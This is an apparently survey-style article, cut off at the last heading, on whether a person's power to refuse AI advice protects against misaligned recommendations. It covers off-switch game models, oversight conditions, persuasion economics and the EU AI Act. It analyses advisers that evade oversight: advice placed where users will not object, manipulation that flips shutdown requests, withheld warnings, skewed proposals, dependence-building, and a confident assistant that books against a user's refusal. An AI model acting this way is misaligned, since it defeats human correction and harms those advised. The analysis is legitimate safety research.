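# Human Override of AI Advice as a Safeguard Against Misaligned Recommendations

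## What the override is meant to do

With human override of AI advice, an AI system makes a recommendation and a person decides whether to follow it, choose something else or do nothing. An override is any case in which the person rejects the recommendation. Software that flags suspect regions on medical scans works this way, as do tools that score loan applicants or rank job candidates. Override is appealing as a safeguard because a harmful recommendation does no harm until somebody follows it. It is harder to say how much protection this gives, especially when the recommendations serve aims that the person does not share.

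### Acting, advising and two sources of bad advice

People can limit the damage from a system that acts directly only by stopping it, but a system that advises affects the world through the people who listen to it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of each. A factory robot might need a stop button or a manual control, while for a tool that recommends university applicants to an admissions committee, it may be enough that someone can disregard the output. If nobody is paying attention, the robot carries on, but the recommendation has no effect until someone acts on it. That difference disappears once people approve recommendations without reading them, because the recommendations then take effect unchecked, as the robot's actions do.

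Advice can be bad because the adviser is mistaken or because it is misaligned, meaning that its recommendations serve aims different from those of the person advised or of the people the decision affects. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for averting severe harm from advanced AI, draws a similar line between mistakes and misalignment. In its example of a mistake, an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. In its example of misalignment, a system gives confident answers that stand up to human scrutiny although it knows they are incorrect. The paper uses "know" very broadly, to include cases where training has made a bias instinctive or has convinced the system that a harmful action is good.

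Judging misalignment by the developer's intent suits a developer better than it suits a person taking advice. A shopping assistant that steers customers towards the goods with the highest margin may do exactly what its developer wanted, but it is still misaligned from the customer's point of view.

The person receiving bad advice usually cannot tell whether it comes from error or misalignment, because either can produce the same recommendation. Errors occur where the system is weak, and a person whose weaknesses lie elsewhere will catch many of them. A misaligned adviser with an accurate picture of its audience can place harmful recommendations where the audience is least likely to object. A person's good record of catching errors is therefore only weak evidence that they would catch advice tailored to get past them. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing,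 to deal with most mistakes because there is no adversary, but against misalignment they propose security measures that treat the system as an untrusted insider.

### Where the claim comes from

In *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, De Peuter and Kaski (2022) write that advice can reduce the negative effects of value misalignment. They designed an assistant that infers a person's goals and suggests actions, and tested it in simulations with modelled people. They prefer advising to acting because considering a suggestion takes little effort and can help a great deal, while bad advice "can be swiftly rejected". Advice also keeps the person in control, which they call a minimum requirement wherever safety is a concern. Their closing ethical statement describes assistance through advice as a promising solution to the value alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI system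 to pursue what people actually want.

They add that advice is safe "only if the agent is likely to reject bad advice", where "agent" means the person receiving it. Particular biases could lead someone to follow bad advice, they note, but the assistant can allow for these if its designers have modelled them. In the ethical statement, they warn that an assistant with a highly accurate model of a person might exploit the person's biases to weaken his or her control. The knowledge that lets a well-meaning assistant phrase good advice acceptably would also let a misaligned one do the same with bad advice.

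The only objective of De Peuter and Kaski's assistant is the person's own reward, and its advice becomes misaligned when it infers that reward badly or misjudges how the person decides. Every rejection in that setting works as a correction, because the assistant revises its estimate of what the person wants. An adviser with settled aims of its own could use the same rejections to learn which advice the person will accept. The general wording of the ethical statement therefore covers much more than the case that De Peuter and Kaski built.

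Nor does their citation close the gap. For the value alignment problem they refer to Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, a technical report on systems that learn by maximising a reward signal. Everitt and Hutter define misalignment as the expected absolute difference between the system's utility and the human designer's, with both put on a common scale. From the definition they derive a lower bound:

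true value to the human ≥ the system's success by its own measure − misalignment

The bound is a lower limit, so a badly aligned system can still be useful. In 2018 Everitt and Hutter thought this was true of most existing AI, which was too limited to pursue its poorly chosen goals very far. For highly intelligent systems, they expected the true value to fall rapidly as misalignment grew. The rest of their analysis sorts the sources of misalignment by where the reward comes from. People design a reward function, judge the system and reward it directly, or supply data from which it learns what to reward. The analysis does not include a person rejecting a recommendation from the system.

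Everitt and Hutter list putting a human in the loop only as a partial remedy for one fault, a system's tampering with its own observations. In several of their hypothetical cases, the human is the weak point. A household robot takes its owner's vinyl records hostage and breaks one whenever the owner gives less than full reward. Another system gives its supervisor false memories of good deeds for which it is still owed a reward. The citation supports De Peuter and Kaski's description of the problem but not advice as its solution, so the case for the override has to rest on other evidence.

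### Two baselines and a worked example

Any claim that an override reduces harm needs a baseline for comparison. This can be automation, where the AI's choice takes effect and nobody can reject it, or unassisted judgment, where the person decides without AI advice. An override may reduce harm relative to one baseline but not the other. Arguments about safety tend to use the automation baseline, since they concern what the human adds. A hospital or bank deciding whether to bring in an AI adviser also needs the unassisted baseline, because it could choose to do without one.

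In an invented example, an AI system gives good advice in 90% of cases and harmful advice in the other 10%. Following good advice is worth +1 to the person, and following harmful advice is worth −10. Rejected advice is worth 0, assuming the person then does what they would have done without the AI, so the unassisted baseline is also 0. The person has separate rejection rates for good and harmful advice, each being the share of that kind of advice they turn down.

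| Who decides | Good advice rejected | Bad advice rejected | Benefit per case | Harm per case | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI alone (automation baseline) | 0% | 0% | 0.90 | 1.00 | −0.10 |
| A discriminating person | 20% | 60% | 0.72 | 0.40 | +0.32 |
| An indiscriminate person | 20% | 20% | 0.72 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| A perfect judge | 0% | 100% | 0.90 | 0 | +0.90 |
| The person without advice (unassisted baseline) | – | – | – | – | 0 |

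Acting alone, the system does slightly more harm than good, although nine in ten of its choices are sound. The discriminating person gets a clear gain from the same recommendations, even while accepting 40% of the harmful ones. The indiscriminate person rejects good advice just as often but rejects much less of the bad. Rejecting a fifth of all recommendations removes a fifth of both the benefit and the harm, so four fifths of the original loss remains. Indiscriminate rejection can only reduce the loss here, and the loss reaches zero only when the person rejects every recommendation.

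If *g* is the rejection rate for good advice and *r* is the rejection rate for bad advice, the average result is 0.9(1 − *g*) − (1 − *r*). This exceeds the automation baseline of −0.1 when *r* is greater than 0.9*g*, and the unassisted baseline of 0 when *r* is greater than 0.1 + 0.9*g*. A person who rejects 20% of good advice must therefore reject more than 18% of bad advice to improve on automation, and 28% to break even with working unassisted. Someone who rejects 20% of all advice regardless of quality falls between these thresholds, so they improve on the machine but would have done better without it. The break-even point rises as people reject more good advice. A person who rejects half of it has to reject 55% of bad advice to break even.

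Overriding can also make results worse. If harmful advice caused a loss of 5 instead of 10, the AI acting alone would yield +0.4 per case, and the indiscriminate person would reduce that to +0.32. This person gains from having the adviser but would gain more by never overriding it. The frequency of harmful advice matters just as much. If the loss is 10 again but harmful advice rises from 10% to 20% of cases, the discriminating person ends at −0.16 despite being as careful as before. The AI acting alone would have yielded −1.2, so the override prevents most of the damage, but the person would do better to switch the adviser off.

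In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. They distinguish error detection from synergy, a distinction that fits these numbers. In error detection, a person spots inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. Synergy is more demanding because, at its fullest, the person and the AI together outperform either one alone, which here means beating both baselines. A person can detect many errors without achieving that.

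The automation baseline, which holds the recommendations fixed and removes the person, can overstate the benefit of an override. Its recommendations come from a system designed to advise, and designers might well have made a system meant to act alone behave differently. De Peuter and Kaski note that a system unsure of someone's goals must be more risk-averse when it acts than when it advises, since it cannot count on the person to stop a bad decision.

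### What has to be true of the person

The 60% in the example is an assumption, and the override's value as a safeguard depends on whether real people come close to it. Sterz and colleagues hold that a person overseeing an AI system reduces risk only if they have causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. Applied to advice, these conditions become five assumptions once independence from the adviser is added as a separate requirement.

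- The person can tell good advice from bad. If not, the two rejection rates are equal and the override merely scales the outcome down. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to get harder as the gap in capability between system and supervisor widens, and for sufficiently powerful systems they do not rely on human overseers alone.
- The person judges independently. Independence means that a person's mistakes are unrelated to the adviser's mistakes and uninfluenced by its advice. A doctor who learned from the same flawed records as the software will tend to miss what it misses. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking, undermines independence even in someone who would have judged correctly alone.
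- The person is free to refuse. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. If an employer reinstated half of everything the discriminating person turned down, the gain in the example would shrink from +0.32 to +0.11. Attention belongs here too, because a refusal needs someone awake enough to make it, and dull monitoring work wears attention down.
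- A safe alternative exists. The example sets the value of rejection at 0. The discriminating person rejects 24% of all recommendations, so if each refusal cost 1 in delay or lost care, the gain would drop to +0.08; at a cost of about 1.33 it would vanish.
- The person shares the values of those affected. The scores of +1 and −10 belong to whoever lives with the result. A loan officer on commission may see nothing wrong with a recommendation that ruins the borrower, and will wave it through with perfect judgement and complete freedom to refuse.

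Failure on any one of these can undo the protection, and some failures are hard to see from outside. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

### The override in law

European law nevertheless relies on the override. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, those that could seriously affect health, safety or fundamental rights, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output in any particular situation. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, particularly with systems that supply information or recommendations for human decisions. For remote biometric identification,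 nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately verified it, with exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. None of these duties applies yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk obligations. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Most of the technical standards specifying the requirements are still in development.

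Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first norm of EU law to name a cognitive bias, but doubt that it will be easy to enforce. Providers must enable awareness of automation bias, but the organisations that deploy the systems control workload, training and working conditions, which also influence it. Proving the bias is harder still, because it usually takes many decisions and requires knowing what the unbiased decisions would have been. Suppose that the provider of a hiring tool promises to select women at no less than 80% of the rate for men, and the tool then picks four of ten men and three of ten women, a ratio of 75%. A recruiter who accepts the list may have deferred to the tool, or may have looked at the candidates and found the choice fair. EU discrimination law, which has relied less on statistics than on context, need not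 adopt the provider's threshold, and court proceedings have no standard of correctness outside the procedure itself. The same difficulty affects any measure of overrides, since nobody can calculate what share of bad recommendations a person rejected until people agree on which ones were bad.

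## Models of a person who can refuse a proposal

In the worked example, a perfect judge turned an average loss of 0.10 into an average gain of 0.90 by rejecting only the harmful advice. A few related mathematical models generalise that calculation. Researchers built them to work out when a machine that takes actions has reason to let a person switch it off. A machine that announces an action and waits for permission is much like an adviser, so the models also help to show how valuable the power to refuse is and how it can fail.

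### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot that is considering a single action. The human knows *U*, the action's value to them, but the robot can only estimate it. The robot moves first and has three options.

- It can act straight away, bypassing the human. The result is *U*.
- It can switch itself off. The result is 0.
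- It can defer, which means proposing the action and waiting. The human then allows the action, for a result of *U*, or switches the robot off, for a result of 0.

Both players receive the same payoff, because the robot's only goal is to maximise the human's utility. A perfectly rational human allows the action when *U* is zero or more and stops it otherwise. Deferring therefore yields the larger of *U* and 0 each time, written max(*U*, 0). Its expected value is E[max(*U*, 0)], where E stands for the average over everything the robot considers possible. Since max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U*, its average cannot be less than E[*U*], the value of acting. Nor can it be less than 0, the value of switching off. So:

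E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

The left side represents someone who knows *U* choosing separately in each case, while the right side represents the robot choosing one option for all cases. The left side is strictly larger whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. This holds even when the robot is nearly sure the action is good, although the advantage of deferring shrinks as its confidence grows.

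In the worked example, *U* is +1 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. Acting is worth 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1, switching off is worth 0, and deferring is worth 0.9. Without a human to consult, the robot would do best to switch itself off, which would prevent the good actions as well as the bad ones.

The gain from deferring depends entirely on the link between the human's choice and *U*. If lightning sometimes trips the switch, or a human presses it without regard to the merits, deferring is worth only a fraction of E[*U*], which is never more than the value of acting or switching off, whichever is higher.

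### When the person makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who chooses noisily. The probability that this human allows an action is 1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where β measures the noise. At β = 0 the human is perfectly rational, and as β grows the choice approaches a coin toss. Applied to the worked example, the formula gives these results:

| Noise (β) | Good proposals rejected | Bad proposals rejected | Value of deferring |
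|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | +0.90 |
| 1 | 27% | almost 100% | +0.66 |
| 5 | 45% | 88% | +0.38 |
| 10 | 48% | 73% | +0.20 |
| 20 | 49% | 62% | +0.08 |
| Unlimited | 50% | 50% | −0.05 |

Deferring remains better than switching off until β reaches about 54, where the human rejects half of the good proposals and 55% of the bad ones. This is in large part because the formula makes people most reliable when the stakes are highest. At β = 10, the human lets through 27% of proposals worth −10 but almost none worth −100. That may be realistic when the consequences are easy to see, but it is much less realistic when a harmful recommendation looks routine, because a larger harm is no easier to notice if it is hidden.

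Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the link between stakes and accuracy. Their human makes the right choice with some probability, which can differ between good and bad actions. Five numbers then determine what the robot should do: the chance that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and the human's two probabilities of being right. The value of deferring is:

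P(good) × P(allowed if good) × average gain − P(bad) × P(allowed if bad) × average loss

For the worked example this is 0.9(1 − *g*) − (1 − *r*), the same expression as before, with *g* and *r* the rejection rates for good and bad advice. Deferring beats acting when the harm prevented by correct refusals exceeds the benefit lost through mistaken ones. (The condition printed in the paper's corollary can never hold, since neither of its terms can be positive, but the correct one follows directly from the expected values.)

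Human error also changes what a well-meaning robot should want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which would be irresponsible to offer the toddler a big red off switch. For a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they derive:

advantage of deferring = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × P(correction)

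Responsiveness is the average rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow the action as *U* rises. A correction is any case where the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains from a human whose choices track *U*, and the second is what it would lose if the same corrections were made at random. The toddler's choices hardly track *U*, and the car is already fairly sure how to get to preschool.

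Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot becomes less useful if designers try to secure its deference by making it very unsure of itself. The robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and exaggerating that uncertainty loses more value when the robot has more actions to choose from.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models a robot that learns the human's preferences before it decides. The human first reports a set of choices, such as between risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The robot estimates the human's tastes from these choices, then implements a new recipe, keeps the old one or asks the human. The human's choices at both stages contain random noise, so nearly equal recipes are easy to confuse. If the human makes no mistakes, asking is never worse for the robot than deciding alone.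 If the human does make mistakes, a robot with no uncertainty should never ask, and an uncertain one should ask only when the expected benefit of correction outweighs the expected loss from error. If each message also carries a small penalty, a robot with no uncertainty never asks, even when the human makes no mistakes.

In 1,000 simulations, the robot learned about the human's tastes from 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its best estimate of those tastes never deferred. Three other methods kept track of uncertainty with varying precision. All three led the robot to defer in some cases, and their decisions were broadly similar. An ordinary engineering shortcut, such as keeping only the best estimate, can therefore remove a system's reason to consult people without changing its goals.

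### An objection to the argument for deference

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons why a robot that pursues human preferences might still refuse to defer. One is that it might not value information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken their result to a theorem that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off in expectation. That theorem covers agents that maximise expected utility and are certain to revise their beliefs by the rules of probability. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to learn, because evidence can mislead. An agent that sees some chance of its own reasoning going wrong may also prefer not to learn, and no real machine can be sure of updating exactly, because that takes too much computation. Neth shows that a robot could rationally avoid information but does not estimate how often one would. Neth also assumes,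 for the sake of argument, that AI systems follow decision rules of this kind.

The other reason is that the human's answer may be misleading. In Neth's example, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Asking an infallible Alice is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Rob asks. If Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whichever way her preference lies, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, which is less than booking at once if ε exceeds about 1.2%.

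The arithmetic is right, but the very low threshold comes from Rob's confidence. Let *G* be the average gain from good proposals, weighted by how often they occur, and *L* the average loss from bad ones, weighted likewise. A robot facing a human with error rate ε should defer when:

ε < min(*G*, *L*) / (*G* + *L*)

For the hotel, *G* is 40.5 and *L* is 0.5, which gives Neth's threshold of 1.2%. In the worked example, *G* is 0.9 and *L* is 1.0, which gives a threshold of 47%. A person who errs one time in ten would therefore be worth consulting in the worked example but not in the hotel case. Neth is still right that no error rate above zero guarantees deference, because the threshold approaches zero as the robot becomes more confident.

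Suppose Alice errs 2% of the time. Asking her and then obeying is worth 39.68, less than the 40 from booking at once. If Rob could hear her answer and then decide for itself, it would lose nothing by listening, but it would book the hotel whatever she said. After a refusal, Rob should think it about 84% likely that she dislikes the idea, but it would still book because, on its beliefs, she would gain 45 if the refusal was a mistake and lose only 5 if it was sincere. Neth uses this example to separate learning from deferring, since an agent can welcome information from people without letting them decide.

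If Rob's beliefs are accurate, Alice does slightly better on average when he ignores her. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a similar tension in earlier work by Milli and colleagues: when people choose imperfectly, a machine with a good model of their preferences can serve them better than an obedient one. If Rob's beliefs are wrong, ignoring Alice can harm her, because she can no longer correct them. The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying human preferences exactly, but as Neth observes, they now have to give the machine suitable starting beliefs about those preferences, which is presumably no easier.

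An adviser cannot itself book the hotel, so the objection does not make the override less valuable to Alice. But it suggests that even an adviser that cares about her interests would, if confident enough, have a reason to make her less likely to refuse.

### What the game takes for granted

All these results assume that the machine pursues the human's utility. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their game with economic models of employers and employees, in which the two sides have different interests. The human and robot in their game have no inherent misalignment, and problems arise only because nobody can write a reward function that gives the right behaviour in every situation.

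A robot with other aims has no such reason to defer. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 for every action carried out, whatever the effect on the human. In the worked example, acting at once is worth 1 to the robot, deferring to a perfect judge is worth 0.9, and switching off is worth 0. The robot does best by bypassing the human, and making it less sure about *U* does not change this, because *U* is not part of its goal. The game's explanation of why an aligned but uncertain robot would accept an override therefore does not apply to a misaligned one.

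Part of the result still holds for the human. A person who recognises and refuses every harmful proposal receives max(*U*, 0), which is never negative, so hearing proposals cannot leave them worse off, even if all of them are malicious. An adviser that cannot act also cannot bypass the person. The protection then depends entirely on whether the person can recognise harm, which the original game assumes by letting the human know *U*.

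Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, remove that assumption while keeping the shared payoff. In one of their examples, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows which of two versions of an operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the deletion code suits. All four combinations are equally likely:

| Operating system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
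|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the person does best to refuse on the old system and allow on the new one, for an average payoff of +1. The average rises to +1.75 if the assistant runs old-version code without asking and waits only when it has new-version code. The pair thus does best when the assistant sometimes bypasses the person, even though both are perfectly rational and have identical interests. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the person more information can lead the assistant to bypass them more often.

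With full communication, there is again a case for human control. If the assistant reports what kind of code it has, the person can allow the two good combinations and refuse the others, for an average of +2. But the person has to be able to believe the report, which is reasonable when the assistant shares the person's goals and much less so when it does not.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

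Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, take a different approach. They ask how a system must behave for a person with an off switch to be safe, and their answer assumes nothing about the system's aims. In their model the system first does something that may influence the person. The person then either requests a shutdown (*H* = 0) or does not, and the system either shuts down (*S* = 0) or carries on. *U* is again the utility to the human. *U*₀ is what the utility would be if the system were made to shut down, and *x* is everything the person knows when deciding. The three conditions are:

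- **Obedience:** P(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1. If the person requests a shutdown, the system certainly shuts down. The "do" means that this has to hold even for requests the person would not normally make.
- **Vigilance:** if E[*U* | *x*] < E[*U*₀ | *x*], then *H* = 0. The person requests a shutdown whenever, given what they know, going on is expected to be worse than stopping. The system must behave so that this is always true.
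- **Caution:** E[*U*₀] ≥ 0. Shutting the system down leaves the person no worse off, on average, than a neutral level of utility set at 0.

Carey and Everitt illustrate these with a chatbot trained to keep people talking. Half of its users value the conversation (*l* = 1) and half do not (*l* = 0). The chatbot can manipulate the user (*m* = 1) or refrain (*m* = 0). The user's request is *h* = *m* ⊕ *l*, where ⊕ means that manipulation flips the request: without it, users ask to stop exactly when they dislike the conversation, and with it they do the reverse. The chatbot then continues (*s* = 1) or stops (*s* = 0), and the user's utility is *s*(2*l* − 1). This comes to +1 for a conversation the user values, −1 for one they do not, and 0 if the chatbot stops. Three policies give the following results:

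| What the chatbot does | User values the conversation | User does not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrains, then obeys | Continues: +1 | Stops: 0 | +½ |
| Manipulates, then obeys | Stops: 0 | Continues: −1 | −½ |
| Manipulates, then does the opposite of the request | Continues: +1 | Stops: 0 | +½ |

The chatbot in the second row follows every instruction but still harms its users, because it has corrupted the instructions. The chatbot in the third row works out what users really want and gives it to them, but ignores what they say. If users came to care only about being obeyed, this chatbot would score −1, and switching it off would be better.

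When all three conditions hold, the human's expected utility cannot be negative. The proof takes four steps:

1. Take any information *x* that the person might have, and suppose that on learning it they always request a shutdown. By obedience the system shuts down, so E[*U* | *x*] = E[*U*₀ | *x*].
2. Suppose instead that on learning *x* they let the system go on, at least sometimes. Vigilance forbids this wherever going on is expected to be worse than stopping, so E[*U* | *x*] ≥ E[*U*₀ | *x*].
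3. One or the other applies to every *x*. Averaging over all of them, weighted by how often each occurs, gives E[*U*] ≥ E[*U*₀]. The weights are the same on both sides because *x* reaches the person before the system decides whether to shut down.
4. By caution, E[*U*₀] ≥ 0. Therefore E[*U*] ≥ 0.

Carey and Everitt's own proof divides the situations by whether stopping would be better, and reaches the same conclusion. Obedience and vigilance support the argument only through step 3, which guarantees a result no worse than shutdown, but that result could still be disastrous if shutdown would be.

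The guarantee is also modest. Someone who always says stop counts as vigilant but gets no benefit from the system. A system can also still manipulate people in other ways if it does enough good to compensate. Carey and Everitt imagine one that cures cancer while talking its user into giving it more computing power. It is also unclear how to build a system that meets the conditions, because vigilance and caution are defined by what is truly good for the person. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that designers who could specify this exactly would have much less need for an off switch. They suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan's merits or using tools that detect lying, and expect some existing methods to fall short of perfect vigilance.

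### From shutdown to advice

When a shutdown model is applied to advice, the shutdown request corresponds to a refusal and the neutral level to the unassisted baseline. Obedience is then almost automatic, because refusing a recommendation stops it unless software or an employer carries it out anyway.

Caution means that refusing leaves the person no worse off than if they had never had the adviser. Dependence on the adviser undermines this. For example, a clinic might let its specialists go because the software was good enough, so that refusing a recommendation now leads to delay and poor care. If the remaining staff cannot tell good recommendations from bad, accepting everything yields −0.1 per case in the worked example, and refusing everything yields −1. The staff are vigilant when they accept, since refusing would be worse, but the clinic would have been better off, at 0, if it had never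 had the software. Carey and Everitt describe the same loophole in a system that avoids shutdown by becoming indispensable. Because dependence tends to build up gradually, a single check may miss it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps and requires that no move increase the expected loss of human control compared with doing nothing.

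The safeguard therefore depends mostly on vigilance. A vigilant person refuses whenever what they know makes accepting worse on average than refusing, though they may still accept some harmful recommendations. The discriminating person in the worked example, who rejects 20% of good advice and 60% of bad, can meet this standard. Suppose all they have is an impression that a recommendation looks fine or looks wrong. Recommendations that look fine are worth +0.42 each on average and those that look wrong are worth −1.75, so the best they can do is accept the first group and refuse the second. The indiscriminate person, who rejects 20% of everything, is not vigilant, because the recommendations they accept are worth −0.1 on average.

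A vigilant person can therefore still suffer serious harm in individual cases. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that proposes to fetch an item from a high shelf. The retrieval is worth +430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket is about to give way. The robot's sensors can detect which is true, but the operator knows only that 30% of such proposals are hazardous. The expected value is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49, so she lets the robot proceed and loses 840 three times in ten. If she could rely on the robot to warn her of a bad bracket, she would stop those retrievals and average +301 before the cost of the warnings. Although the robot shares her goals, it keeps quiet if it expects her to disregard the warning.

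Manipulation defeats vigilance by giving the person false beliefs. The chatbot does this crudely, by reversing the user's request. An adviser can do it more subtly, because it often supplies much of the information the person uses to judge its advice. It need not lie about any particular case. For example, the operator is right to accept proposals as long as fewer than about 34% are hazardous. If a misaligned robot chose its proposals so that half were hazardous, she would lose an average of 205 on each one she accepted, but she would keep accepting them as long as she believed that only 30% were hazardous.

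## Models of an adviser that picks its advice to serve its own aims

The warehouse operator ended up worse off only because she did not know how the robot chose its proposals. Economists have long studied advisers like the robot, usually modeling them as lobbyists, sellers or prosecutors. In these models, the adviser predicts how the person will react and picks its advice to get the reaction it wants. The harm it can do depends heavily on what the person knows about its aims and methods.

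### A person who knows the adviser's rule

The most favourable result comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). In its main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as often as possible, whether or not the defendants are guilty. The judge wants just verdicts and considers convicting an innocent person as bad as acquitting a guilty one. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for instance which witnesses to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but he must by law report the full result. The judge knows how he designed the investigation, and why.

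Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time. A perfect investigation would make her right every time, but it would give the prosecutor convictions in only 30% of cases. He does best with one that incriminates every guilty defendant and also three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, the evidence then falls as follows:

| | Evidence points to guilt | Evidence points to innocence |
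|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 |

The judge convicts all 60 defendants whom the evidence incriminates. Half of them are guilty, so she is equally likely to be right whether she convicts or acquits, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then does what the prosecutor prefers. She gets 30 convictions and 40 acquittals right, so she is again correct in 70% of cases.

The judge's power to refuse limits how many innocent people the prosecutor can incriminate. If the investigation incriminated 40 innocent people instead of 30, only 30 of the 70 incriminated defendants would be guilty, and she would acquit all 70. Because the prosecutor stays within this limit, she never uses her power to refuse, and a log of her overrides would be empty. If he could hand down the verdicts himself, he would convict all 100 defendants and be right 30% of the time. The override therefore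 raises accuracy from 30% to 70% compared with the automation baseline, but accuracy is no higher than in the unassisted baseline.

Anyone who knows the adviser's rule and draws the right conclusions from it can always ignore the advice, so on average they do no worse with it than without it. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if persuasion does systematically harm people, limited rationality may be the cause. They also point out that the judge would gain from even a little evidence of her own, since the prosecutor leaves her exactly undecided whenever he wants a conviction.

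This floor protects the judge but not the defendants. With the investigation, 30 innocent people go to prison instead of 30 guilty people going free. Her score is the same only because she weighs the two errors equally. A judge who required 90% certainty to convict would force the prosecutor to cut the number of innocent people convicted to about three.

All of this assumes that the prosecutor is committed to a procedure the judge knows, and cannot alter or hide the result. Kamenica (2019), in a review of later research, describes this commitment power as the difference between Bayesian persuasion and earlier models of communication. An AI model with fixed weights follows a fixed rule, but few of its users could say what the rule is.

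An AI adviser can end up in the prosecutor's position even without hostile aims. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) models an AI consultant whose user can veto everything it recommends. The consultant's reward depends on the conversation, not on what happens afterwards. If it is rewarded for seeming helpful, it may do best by dwelling on surprisingly good or bad features of a product, because a striking point is more convincing than a balanced one. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a rational user gains nothing from the consultant's advice even though all of it is true.

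### An adviser free to say anything

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies an adviser who privately learns the truth and can then send any message without penalty, which economists call cheap talk. The person being advised knows which way the adviser leans, and by how much, but cannot check the message. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the adviser reports only a range in which the truth lies.

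In the standard classroom version, as in lecture slides from Columbia University, the truth is equally likely to be anywhere in an interval, and each side's loss is proportional to the square of the distance between the outcome and the one it wants. Suppose the right dose of a drug could be anything from 0 to 100 mg. The patient wants the right dose, while the adviser wants 10 mg more than that. The adviser cannot credibly give exact figures, because the patient would subtract 10 from whatever the adviser said, the adviser would start adding 20, and so on.

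The adviser can still credibly say whether the right dose is below or above 30. The patient then takes the middle of the range, which is 15 or 65. If the right dose is exactly 30, the adviser would like the patient to take 40, which is equally far from both. Below 30 the adviser prefers the patient to take 15, and above 30 it prefers 65, so it has no reason to lie. The same calculation for other biases gives the most informative reports that a patient could believe:

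| Excess the adviser wants | Credible reports | Patient's typical error | Error if the adviser set the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mg | The exact dose | 0 | 0 |
| 5 mg | Below 13, 13 to 47, above 47 | 12.6 | 5 |
| 10 mg | Below 30, above 30 | 17.6 | 10 |
| 20 mg | Below 10, above 10 | 24.7 | 20 |
| 25 mg or more | None | 28.9 | 25 or more |

When the adviser's bias is common knowledge, its reports get coarser as the conflict between its aims and the patient's grows, until they carry no information. The patient's typical error (the root of the average squared error) is then the same as with no adviser, and it is never larger than that.

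Even so, keeping the final say is better for the patient than automation only when the conflict of interest is large. For any excess below about 29 mg, the patient would do better to let the adviser set the dose, because an adviser in control has no reason to be vague about what it knows.

Different conflicts of interest matter when an adviser can commit in advance to revealing whatever a study finds. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a lobbyist who can commission a study for a politician but cannot falsify its results. The lobbyist's favourite policy is a weighted average of the best policy for society and a fixed extreme. The lobbyist does best to commission a study that reveals everything if the best policy has more than half the weight, and no study if it has less than half. How far away the extreme lies makes no difference, whereas in cheap talk a constant pull in one direction destroys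 information. Under commitment, an adviser whose preferences are closer to the person's may also supply less information, because it needs less evidence to win the person over.

### Advisers with unknown aims

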